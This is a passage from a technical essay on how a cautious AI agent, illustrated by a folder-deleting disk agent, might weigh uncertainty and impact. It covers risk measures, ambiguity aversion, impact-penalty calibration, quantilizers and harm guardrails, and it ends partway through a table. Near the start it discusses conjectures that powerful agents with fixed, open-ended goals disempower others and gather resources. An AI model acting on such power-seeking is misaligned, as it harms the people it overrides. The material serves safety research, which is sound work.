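Eckersley asks how uncertain an agent must be to avoid committing itself to such a violation. One option is a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes undecided. At least two of the comparisons in the cycle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Another option is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. With n principles in the cycle, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, because every complete ranking violates at least one and the n probabilities therefore add up to at least 1. The agent must then give at least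 one of the four principles above at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong.

These theorems set a minimum for uncertainty but don't determine what an agent should do. Eckersley suggests, for example, that the agent take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask a person.

Eckersley also proposed two conjectures that link uncertainty about values to impact. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disable or disempower others, because others might interfere. The second is that powerful agents whose objectives are uncertain will try to disable or disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. If the second conjecture is true, making an agent less sure of its values would be enough to limit its impact.

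Neither conjecture has been proved, and the second has a problem. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted average of several utility functions behaves exactly like one that is certain of that average, because the average is itself a utility function. If the first conjecture applies to the average, the second must be false for this agent. Uncertainty could change the agent's behaviour if it expects to learn more about its objectives, or if it follows a rule other than averaging. But an agent that expects to learn might also try to acquire resources in the meantime, since they would be useful for whichever objective turned out to be right.

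### Separate inputs and separate gauges

An agent that bases its decisions only on one measure of uncertainty and one measure of impact can easily lack information it needs. Suppose it measures uncertainty as entropy and impact as the difference between the best and worst outcomes of deleting the folder. The entropy is 0.08 bits and the difference is 210 whether the probability that the folder is in use is 0.01 or 0.99. But the agent should delete the folder if the probability is 0.01 and archive it if the probability is 0.99.

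Separating the inputs is safer. One team can supply the full probability distribution and another the utilities, and each can start without the other's work. But both teams need evidence besides the agent's choices, because those choices can't show which input is wrong. The forecasting team can compare its probabilities with how often folders turn out to be in use. The utility team can ask folder owners how they would choose if the probabilities were known, or what they would pay to recover a lost file. The teams still have to discuss precision, because the stakes determine how large a forecasting error is acceptable.

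## How should beliefs and consequences be combined in a choice?

An agent with probabilities for states and utilities for outcomes still needs a rule for combining them. So far the disk agent has maximised expected utility, which leads it to delete the old folder. Under some other rules it would archive the folder, even with the same utilities. Decision theorists disagree about whether this extra caution is rational, and about whether a more careful agent needs a different rule or only different numbers.

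### Four rules for one folder

As before, deleting yields 10 if the folder is unused and −200 if it is in use, archiving yields 7 or 2, and the probability of use is 0.01. Four common rules score an action a as follows, where s is the state of the world, p is the agent's probability distribution, and α is a small share of cases, here 5 percent:

- Expected utility: Σ p(s) · u(a, s)
- Value-at-risk: the largest ν for which P(u(a, s) ≥ ν) ≥ 1 − α
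- Conditional value-at-risk: the average of u(a, s) over the worst share α of cases
- Worst case over a credal set: the minimum of Σ q(s) · u(a, s) over all distributions q in the set

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Simeone works out which form of uncertainty an agent needs for each rule.

| Rule | Form of uncertainty needed | Delete | Archive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
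| Expected utility | One probability distribution | 7.90 | 6.95 | Delete |
| Value-at-risk, worst 5% | A suitable prediction set | 10 | 7 | Delete |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 5% | One distribution, accurate for the worst outcomes | −32 | 6 | Archive |
| Worst case, probability of use from 0 to 0.05 | A credal set | −0.5 | 6.75 | Archive |

Value-at-risk is the utility an agent can count on with 95 percent probability. The folder is unused 99 percent of the time, so the value-at-risk of deleting it is 10. It would still be 10 if the possible loss were 200 million instead of 200. As Simeone notes, value-at-risk limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are.

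Conditional value-at-risk accounts for severity by averaging utility over the worst cases. The worst 5 percent consist of the 1 percent in which the folder is in use and another 4 percent in which it isn't, so deleting scores (0.01 × −200 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −32. Simeone shows that this average is also the lowest expected utility over a credal set, the set of all distributions q with q(s) ≤ p(s)/α in every state s, where p is the agent's belief. When α is 0.05, the probability of use can rise to 0.2, which is 20 times what the agent believes. Deleting has an expected utility of −32 at that probability, just as it did in the office where one old folder in five was in use.

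The last rule starts from a set of distributions, called a credal set. Both actions do worst when the probability of use is 0.05, where deleting scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−200) = −0.5 and archiving scores 6.75. Using a set helps partly because estimates from limited data are often too optimistic. If 1 percent of folders are in use, about 60 percent of samples of fifty folders will contain none, and an agent that relied on the observed frequency would then value deletion at 10 instead of 7.90. Simeone proves that if the credal set contains the true distribution with 95 percent probability, the true expected utility of the chosen action is at least its worst-case score with at least that probability.

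The rules also differ in how they treat many decisions together. Suppose folders are in use independently of one another. An agent that maximises value-at-risk deletes each folder if it considers them one at a time. But the chance that at least one of ten folders is in use is 9.6 percent. If the agent must delete or archive all ten together, deleting therefore scores 9 × 10 − 200 = −110 and archiving scores 65, so it archives folders it would have deleted separately.

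With 3,000 folders, conditional value-at-risk favours deletion, because the rare losses average out and the number of folders in use is probably close to thirty. The worst case over the credal set still favours archiving, because the same unknown rate applies to every folder, and if that rate is 0.05, about 150 are in use.

### Prediction sets and value-at-risk

An agent that maximises value-at-risk needs only a suitable prediction set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, and Simeone gives a short proof for a single observation.

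Take any set C that contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − α. Whenever the true state is in C, action a yields at least its worst utility in C. It therefore yields that much with a probability of at least 1 − α, so its value-at-risk, V(a), is at least that high. Now take the set of all states in which a yields V(a) or more. By the definition of value-at-risk, this set has a probability of at least 1 − α, and the worst utility of a within it is at least V(a). Together these two steps give

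The value of an action a, written V(a), is the highest utility that the action meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. Formally, V(a) = max min u(a, s), where the minimum is over the states s in a set C and the maximum is over all sets C with P(C) ≥ 1 − α.

The highest value-at-risk of any action is therefore the maximum of this expression over both actions and sets. An agent given the best set only has to take the action whose worst outcome in that set is best.

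For the disk agent, the best set contains only "unused", which has a probability of 0.99. Deleting scores 10 on this set and archiving scores 7, so the agent deletes. A set that contains both "unused" and "in use" also meets the 95 percent requirement, but the worst scores are then −200 for deleting and 2 for archiving, so the agent archives. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best set contains every outcome for which the chosen action reaches its guaranteed utility. Designers can't generally build such a set by taking only the most probable outcomes.

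Kiyani and colleagues consider an agent that knows only that its prediction set contains the truth often enough. They prove that, when α is below one half, no way of using the set gives a better guarantee against the least favourable distribution of data than choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. But Hullman and colleagues point out that maximising the worst case may not suit the task, and that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its members is. An agent maximising expected utility could not recover the figure of 7.90 from a set that contained both outcomes.

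Agents rarely know the true distribution for each case, so Kiyani and colleagues prove their main result for a guarantee that holds on average over cases. The agent promises a utility of at least ν(x) for each case x, and maximizes the average promise while keeping at least 95 percent of its promises.

A guarantee that holds on average across all actions can be met even when one type of action is dangerous. Suppose an agent archives 95 folders without a problem and deletes five others, all of which turn out to be in use. The agent meets a 95 percent guarantee even though every deletion was a mistake. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for each type of action, so at least 95 percent of deletions must turn out as promised.

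This stricter requirement weakens the link between prediction sets and choices. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best sets that satisfy it lead to a policy that also satisfies it, but some other policy may do better. This is because the sets determine which folders the agent deletes, and they must be reliable on those same folders. An agent might rarely fail if it deleted only the obviously temporary folders. But if its sets also lead it to delete some borderline ones, it may have to enlarge the sets and go back to archiving. In experiments on two real datasets, the method had a much lower failure rate for each action than earlier methods, with competitive utility. It still limits only how often deletions fail, so a single failure can do as much harm as before.

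### Ellsberg's urn

The dispute about worst-case rules goes back to a thought experiment in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The paper describes situations in which many reasonable people don't wish to follow Savage's axioms. In one version, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 balls that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays 10 or nothing.

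| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 6.67 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 to 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Most people prefer the bet on black to the bet on red, and the bet on red or yellow to the bet on black or yellow. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that they thought black more probable than red, and the second would mean the opposite. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same payoff in some state, that payoff should not affect the choice between them. The bets on black and red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Changing that payoff to 10 in both bets turns them into the bets on black or yellow and red or yellow, and most people then reverse their preference.

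Ellsberg called this lack of reliable probabilities "ambiguity", and theorists now call a preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. He tried his examples on leading decision theorists, including Savage, who made choices that violated his own axioms and stood by them after reflection. A minority of people preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought these people were no less reasonable.

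Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in final form in 1989, suggested that people have too little information to settle on one distribution and so consider a set of them. They then judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. This gives 3.33 for black against 0 for red, and 6.67 for red or yellow against 3.33 for black or yellow, as in the usual choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler based the rule on six axioms about an agent's preferences between acts:

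- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
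- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

They proved that an agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when its preferences match a ranking of options by their lowest expected utility across some closed, convex set of distributions, for some utility function. If the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy, the set is unique.

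Expected utility theory extends certainty-independence by requiring that mixing two acts with any third act, not only a sure outcome, leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this rules out a preference for hedging. The bets on red and on yellow each have a worst expected prize of 0, so their agent is indifferent between them. A half-and-half mixture of the two pays 5 on either colour and has an expected prize of 3.33 whatever the proportions in the urn, so the agent prefers it to either bet. The stronger axiom forbids this preference. If the two bets are equally good, mixing each with the bet on red must give equally good results, and mixing the bet on red with itself just gives the bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom for mixtures with a sure outcome because a sure outcome can't serve as a hedge.

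The theorem describes the preferences an agent must have if it follows the worst-case rule, but it doesn't establish that the set behind those preferences fits the evidence. It therefore doesn't determine whether the disk agent should consider probabilities up to 0.05 or up to 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the set can also be read as all the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. Their rule is then the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for problems with no known prior.

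### Separating beliefs from caution

A credal set from 0 to 0.05 might belong to an agent with poor data or to one with better data and a more cautious temperament. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their agent gives a weight μ(q) to each distribution q that it considers relevant, and scores an action by

Σ μ(q) · φ(Σ q(s) · u(a, s))

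The inner sum is the expected utility of the action if q is right. The function φ expresses the agent's attitude to not knowing which q is right. If φ is a straight line, the agent averages over the distributions and maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, a drop in expected utility counts for more than an equally large gain, so the agent is averse to ambiguity. If φ gets steeper, the agent likes unknown odds.

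Suppose the disk agent gives a weight of 0.8 to a distribution in which the folder is certainly unused and 0.2 to one in which the probability of use is 0.05. The average probability of use is again 0.01. A convenient choice of φ is −e^(−kx)/k, where a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. For each action, the table gives the sure utility that the agent would find equally good.

| Aversion to ambiguity, k | Delete | Archive | Choice |
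|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 7.90 | 6.95 | Delete |
| 0.05 | 7.41 | 6.95 | Delete |
| 0.1 | 6.84 | 6.95 | Archive |
| 1 | 1.11 | 6.94 | Archive |
| Without limit (worst case) | −0.5 | 6.75 | Archive |

The worst-case rule is the limit of infinite aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore see a dilemma in using it. If the credal set contains exactly the distributions the agent thinks relevant, the agent must be infinitely averse to ambiguity. If the set also reflects the agent's attitude to ambiguity, nobody can tell from the set alone how much the agent knows.

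The smooth model needs weights, which a credal set doesn't include. Someone who favours expected utility can then ask why an agent with such weights doesn't simply average. Klibanoff and colleagues reply with the example of a manager who consults several experts. Her best guess might be that a certain expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed. She has much less evidence for this guess than for a known 20 percent chance in a lottery, so she may want to treat it with more caution.

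The original axioms also refer to bets on which distribution is right, and in many cases nobody could settle such a bet. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the model without these bets, using only preferences between ordinary acts. They study the special case in which the agent believes that data could in principle reveal the true distribution. The disk agent could believe this about the share of folders in use, but could hardly believe it about an event that can happen only once.

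### Free information and changed plans

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable only if the agent acts once. Suppose an agent will win 10 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and can add a bet on either black or red. Before the draw, it prefers to add red, because a bet on red or yellow is worth 6.67, while a bet on black or yellow may be worth only 3.33. The agent then learns that the drawn ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the probability of black now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of red from 0 to 2/3. The worst expected prize is 3.33 for black and 0 for red, so the agent switches to black.

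An agent that foresees this switch has a reason to avoid the announcement. If it must choose before the announcement, it bets on red, which it values at 6.67. If it hears the announcement first, it will bet on black, which it values at 3.33 beforehand. It would give up as much as 3.33 to remain ignorant. An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can do even worse, because its successive choices can leave it with less in every state than another plan would have.

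The disk agent could have the same problem with a log. Suppose it is sure that a folder's probability of use is exactly 0.01, and it finds a log that lists each folder as used or unused. It doesn't know how reliable the log is, so it considers every reliability from 0 to 1. Whichever entry it reads, its probability of use will range from 0 to 1, and it will archive the folder because deleting could lose 200. But before it opens the log, it values deleting at 7.90 and archiving at 6.95, so it prefers to leave the log closed. An agent that maximised expected utility, and thought the log as likely to be wrong as right, would read it, learn nothing and delete the folder.

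Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the agent's problem in such cases is that it can't commit itself, not that it is averse to information as such. If it could bind itself in advance to bet on red, the announcement wouldn't harm it. The disk agent could likewise choose a plan before it opens the log. The plan with the best worst case is to delete the folder whatever the log lists, which is worth 7.90. A plan that follows the log is worth only 4.93 if the log is always wrong.

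Siniscalchi explains that a theory of choice can fully have only two of these three features:

- It allows every attitude to ambiguity.
- It is consequentialist, which means that only payoffs and events that are still possible affect a choice.
- It is dynamically consistent, which means that the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's rule for updating preferences. Ellsberg's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, so anyone who holds them must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency, at least in part. Similar results hold when the probabilities are known but the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, so an agent that uses value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk can also change its plans.

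An agent that gives up consequentialism can stick to its plan, but its choices then depend on things that can no longer matter. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give the example of an agent that can first pay a fee for a prize on yellow. It plans to bet on red if it pays and on black if it doesn't. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it can't win the prize or recover any fee it paid, whichever color it bets on. A dynamically consistent agent will still let its bet depend on whether it paid, which resembles the mistake of counting sunk costs.

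The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of distributions an agent may use. In the urn example, the probability that the ball is yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability that it is black if it isn't yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1. The agent's set would have to include every combination of the two. The agent then prefers black both before and after the announcement, so its plan no longer changes. But its set includes distributions that give black a probability as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black.

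Even a dynamically consistent agent can be averse to partial information. Li (2015) proves that this aversion occurs exactly when the agent's preferences have a property called event complementarity, which is closely related to ambiguity aversion in the popular models.

Both sides in the dispute call a choice rational if people would stand by it after somebody explained the consequences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people would be embarrassed by their choices. Siniscalchi is not embarrassed, and says that critics who object are expressing their own tastes. This test can't settle the dispute if people react differently. It is also less relevant to an artificial agent, whose designer can ask which failure would do more damage. A disk agent that avoids its logs will miss the reliable ones too, so committing to a plan seems better when the designer can foresee what the agent might learn.

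### Remote possibilities

A worst-case rule can also let an unlikely possibility determine the choice by itself. The disk agent archives the folder if its credal set contains any probability of use above 0.0146, whether half of its models give a probability that high or only one in a thousand does.

Caution about one action can also lead the agent to choose another that is no safer. Suppose the agent can't rule out a 1 percent chance that archiving will corrupt the disk, with a loss of 1,000. The worst-case score for archiving then falls from 6.75 to about −3.3. Deleting scores −0.5 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. But doing nothing scores 0 only because nobody has listed the ways a full disk might cause harm.

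One reply is to keep far-fetched distributions out of the set, and another is to give them less weight. In the smooth model with k = 0.1, reducing the weight on the 0.05 distribution from 0.2 to 0.02 changes the choice back to deletion, which scores 9.64 against 6.99 for the alternative. Their worst-case scores stay at −0.5 and 6.75. Ellsberg's own rule was also a compromise, giving weight ρ to expected utility under the agent's best estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst case. With a best estimate of 0.01 and a range from 0 to 0.05, the disk agent deletes the folder if ρ is above 0.88.

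Expected utility has a similar problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-unit loss lowers an action's expected utility by 1,000 units, which is enough to decide most choices about folders. Value-at-risk avoids this by leaving out any loss less probable than α, but this also excludes the 1 percent chance of losing a file that somebody needs.

### Whether correct stakes are enough

Those who favour expected utility can reply that an agent with the right numbers is already cautious enough. If deletion seems reckless, then losing a needed folder must be worse than −200 or more likely than 0.01, and someone should correct the figure. If the loss is greater than 295, the agent archives the folder under the existing rule. If the utilities already include everything that is bad about the loss, a worst-case rule counts part of it twice. The extra caution also loses utility. If 1 percent of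 folders really are in use, an agent that archives 10,000 folders instead of deleting them gives up about 9,500 units.

This works for the folder, but adjusting the stakes can't reproduce Ellsberg's choices. Every bet pays either 10 or nothing, so changing the prize's value affects all four alike. Letting that value depend on the colour of the ball would not help either, because the product of probability and utility would have to be larger for black than for red to explain one choice, and smaller to explain the other. Someone who thinks expected utility is enough must therefore say that these choices are mistaken.

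Al-Najjar and Weinstein do say this, and they explain the mistake without a new theory of rationality. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet on unknown odds may have arranged them, so expecting the worst is sensible. People then carry the habit over to experiments in which nobody can manipulate the urn. On this account, worst-case reasoning is right only when an opponent may have influenced the odds. The disk agent would have good reason to use it if an outsider could plant evidence that a folder was unused.

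But an agent can also lack a reliable probability when it has no opponent, and expected utility then requires a number that the evidence doesn't supply. When the disk agent has found one folder in use among a hundred, the credal set calculated earlier reaches 0.0294, so the worst-case rule leads to archiving. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the designer must pick one prior from the same family, even with no reason to prefer it to another. The agent deletes the folder if its initial guess at the share of folders in use was 0.2, and archives it if the guess was 0.3.

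## How can the degree of caution be set?

Every cautious rule contains a number that the designer must choose. In conditional value-at-risk it is the share of worst cases to average over, and in an impact penalty it is the penalty's weight. The disk agent deletes the folder at some values and archives it at others, so the designer needs a reason for the chosen value beyond preferring the action it produces.

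### The weight on an impact penalty

Suppose a designer rewards the disk agent only for freed space, which earns 10 for deleting the folder, 7 for archiving it and 0 for doing nothing. This reward ignores the chance that somebody needs the folder, and the designer hopes an impact penalty will make up for that. With the attainable-utility penalties calculated earlier and a weight λ, the scores are

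- Delete: 10 − 1.8λ
- Archive: 7 − 0.7λ
- Do nothing: 0

The agent deletes the folder if λ is below 3/1.1 (about 2.73), archives it if λ is between 2.73 and 10, and does nothing if λ is higher. The designer wants a weight in the middle range but usually can't calculate that range, because this requires knowing the reward and penalty of every action the agent might find.

The useful range of weights also depends on the scale of the rewards because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the weight has to convert units. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by a thousand, the range becomes about 2,730 to 10,000. The range can also differ between folders. If another folder has the same rewards but penalties five times as large, the agent archives it only at weights between 0.55 and 2, so no single weight makes it archive both. Sometimes there is no useful range. If archiving earned 3 instead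 of 7, the agent would delete the folder at weights below 5.56 and do nothing at higher ones.

Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering it in fixed steps can take the agent from inaction to unsafe behavior in a single step. If the designer starts at 12 and lowers the weight by 10, the disk agent does nothing at 12 and deletes the folder at 2. Armstrong and Levinstein had already noted that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely.

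Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating the penalty as a limited resource, with the weight as the reward needed to justify each unit of it. Any weight between 2.73 and 10 leads to the same choice as an instruction to free as much space as possible with a penalty of at most 1. A limit on the penalty may be easier to defend than a weight, but the designer still has to know how much damage a penalty of 1 represents.

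### Adjusting the weight from experience

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, replace the designer's guess with feedback. After each decision, the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies their method to the weight on a penalty like attainable utility:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

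Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The weight rises after a large loss and falls after a safe decision. The average loss over the first t decisions is then at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K]/t

where λ₁ is the starting weight. The guarantee assumes that the agent's rule is "eventually safe", meaning that there is some weight λ_safe such that if λ stays at or above it for K decisions in a row, the average loss over those decisions is no more than α. It makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so it holds even if an opponent picks them.

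In the proof, adding up all the adjustments shows that the average loss equals α plus (λ_now − λ₁)/(ηt). The weight can't rise far above λ_safe, because after K decisions there the losses are too small to push it higher. The extra term is therefore at most a constant divided by t, so it shrinks toward zero.

Suppose one folder in a hundred is in use, deleting a folder in use counts as a loss of 1, and archiving is always safe. The designer sets α to 0.001 and η to 3, so each loss raises the weight by 2.997 and each safe decision lowers it by 0.003. Once the weight falls below 2.73, the agent deletes about a hundred folders before it deletes one that is in use. The weight then jumps to about 5.4, and the agent archives about 900 folders before the weight falls below 2.73 again.

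This meets the target of one loss per thousand decisions, but the agent never learns which folders are in use. While the weight is low, it deletes whatever it finds, including the payroll.

A long safe period also makes the agent slower to become cautious later. If the weight starts at 0 and nobody needs any of the first 2,000 folders, the weight falls to −6. The agent can then destroy three needed folders in a row before it starts archiving. The designer can prevent this by keeping the weight at 0 or above, which doesn't weaken the guarantee.

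A bound on the average gives little protection against a single irreparable loss. With a starting weight of 0, the bound in this example allows about 1.9 losses plus one for every thousand decisions, so it never rules out the first loss. Starting with a high weight only postpones that loss, because every safe decision lowers the weight until the agent takes risks. If the first loss is the firm's only copy of its payroll, becoming more careful afterward does not restore it. The agent must also find out about each loss promptly, which is difficult if the owner opens the folder only once a year.

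Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe setting isn't guaranteed to exist in general. For an impact penalty, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves that, under mild conditions, an agent always takes the baseline action once the penalty's weight is high enough. For the disk agent, this happens above a weight of 10. The agent is then safe only if the baseline action is safe. Letting go of a steering wheel, for example, would be an unsafe baseline. Raising the weight also can't discourage a harmful action whose penalty is zero.

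The designer still has to choose η. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The robot adjusted how strongly it avoided people, aiming to keep an average distance of at least two metres. It crossed faster than a robot that used prediction sets, and it stayed safe when η was high enough. When η was close to zero, it adapted too slowly and hit people.

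A designer with test cases can set the caution before deployment instead. If the next case comes from the same source as n test cases, and more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss on the next case is at most α when the average loss on the test cases is no more than

α − (1 − α)/n

This can't be negative, so the designer needs at least 999 test folders, with no losses among them, to guarantee a rate of one in a thousand. A rate of one in a million requires 999,999. The method is therefore impractical for very rare disasters unless a simulator can supply the cases.

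### Quantilizers

Designers can also limit an agent by restricting how far it can depart from ordinary behavior. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal to do this with a quantilizer. The designer supplies a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to γ.

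Restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution can make any action at most ten times as likely. In general, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The expected cost of a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from γ. This holds for every cost function, so the designer doesn't have to know what the cost is.

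Suppose the disk agent has to choose a plan for a whole server. An administrator's plans free between 0 and 100 gigabytes, distributed evenly, and each gigabyte freed is worth one unit of utility. One plan in 10,000 wipes files that people need, which does 5,000 units of harm that the designer forgot to include in the utility function. This plan also frees the most space, so it always ranks at the top.

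| Fraction q | Chance of the wipe | Average space freed | Expected hidden cost | Space minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the administrator) | 0.0001 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.0001 (takes the top plan) | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | −4,900 |

With q at 0.1, the agent gets nearly all the available space and is still unlikely to wipe the server. No other method that keeps costs within the same bound achieves a higher expected utility. An agent that satisfies the bound for every possible cost can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. The best it can do is give the top actions as much probability as this limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

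The bound is useful only if sampling from γ is already safe. Taylor and colleagues saw this as the main difficulty, because the designer needs a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 percent will probably solve the task. If only one human plan in a million would work, the agent needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows an expected cost up to a million times the human's.

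MIRI lists two further weaknesses. One arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. If half of the administrator's plans do 1,000 units of unforeseen good and half do 1,000 units of unforeseen harm, the average effect is zero. But a quantilizer with q at 0.1 might choose only from the harmful half, and the bound would not prevent this.

The other weakness appears when an agent quantilizes repeated choices separately. Suppose an administrator deletes each of two copies of a backup with a probability of 0.1, independently, so both are lost one time in a hundred. If deletion has the highest expected utility each time, an agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q at 0.1 deletes both copies for certain. This raises the risk of losing the backup by a factor of 100, although each choice stayed within a limit of 10. An agent that quantilized the two choices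 as a single plan would lose both copies at most one time in ten. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms from separate choices, the original limit still holds.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on what the designer leaves out of the stated reward. The guarantee holds if the unstated part of the reward has an upper limit. If the unstated part has only a lower limit, either imitating people or maximising the stated reward gives a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee. The reason is that people's actions may look safe on average only because large unstated benefits offset the harms, and a quantilizer can lose those benefits.

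Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the stated reward was misleading. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop along but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three environments, but one did substantially better than imitation only in the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, even though pinball was the only environment where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

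### Setting the limit from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to choose such a limit. The method caps how many times more likely any action can be under a new policy, which is expected to earn more reward, than under a safe policy. This cap plays the same role as 1/q. The user states an acceptable expected loss, and the method uses data from the safe policy to set the cap.

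The calculation reweights past losses. If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the safe policy, each recorded loss from that action counts three times. Suppose an administrator deletes each folder with a probability of 0.1, whatever it contains, and one deletion in a hundred destroys something people need. The expected loss is 0.001 per folder. An agent that deleted every folder would delete ten times as often, so its expected loss would be 0.01 per folder. If the user will accept 0.005, the cap is 5, so the agent may delete up to half the folders. A real calculation also adds a margin for limited data.

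Prinster and colleagues set the cap by searching upward from the safe policy and stopping before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. If the agent instead tested many caps and picked the highest one that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. The upward search gives a guarantee on the expected loss with a finite amount of data, provided that the environment doesn't change.

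The user no longer has to guess q, but the guarantee covers only the kind of loss in the data. If the administrator's records include no case of a deleted payroll, they provide little information about how much harm deleting one would do. Caution does not always reduce performance. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.

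### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a threshold β to set how cautious a Bayesian agent is. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds β, then applies the worst-case rule to that set. A higher β adds less probable models and makes the agent more cautious. The agent can also let a mentor choose an action.

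Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers never thought of that event. Let E be such an event, for example deleting something from the payroll server. Let μ be the true model of the world, and let μ_E be a model that makes the same predictions until E happens but then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

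If β is high enough, μ_E remains among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, and since zero is the lowest possible reward, the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the probability the agent gave to μ_E at the start. If this was one in a million and the designer wants the risk to be at most 1 percent, β has to be at least 0.99999999. The designer can improve the starting probabilities by letting the mentor act for a while first.

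The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so the agent will also avoid being the first to cause a useful event. A disk agent this cautious would never be the first to try a better backup method. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing the better of the mentor's actions more often. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

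Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They don't show how long this takes. The agent also needs the true model to be among those it considers, and the required calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

A designer can apply the same kind of caution to individual actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. Nobody knows the true probability, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate among sufficiently plausible theories.

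To decide which theories are plausible, it goes through them from most to least probable. It includes a theory if its probability is at least κ times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose the disk agent has three theories about an encrypted folder:

| Theory | Current probability | Probability that deletion is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A: temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 |
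| B: old project files | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C: the only copy of the payroll | 0.01 | 0.9 |

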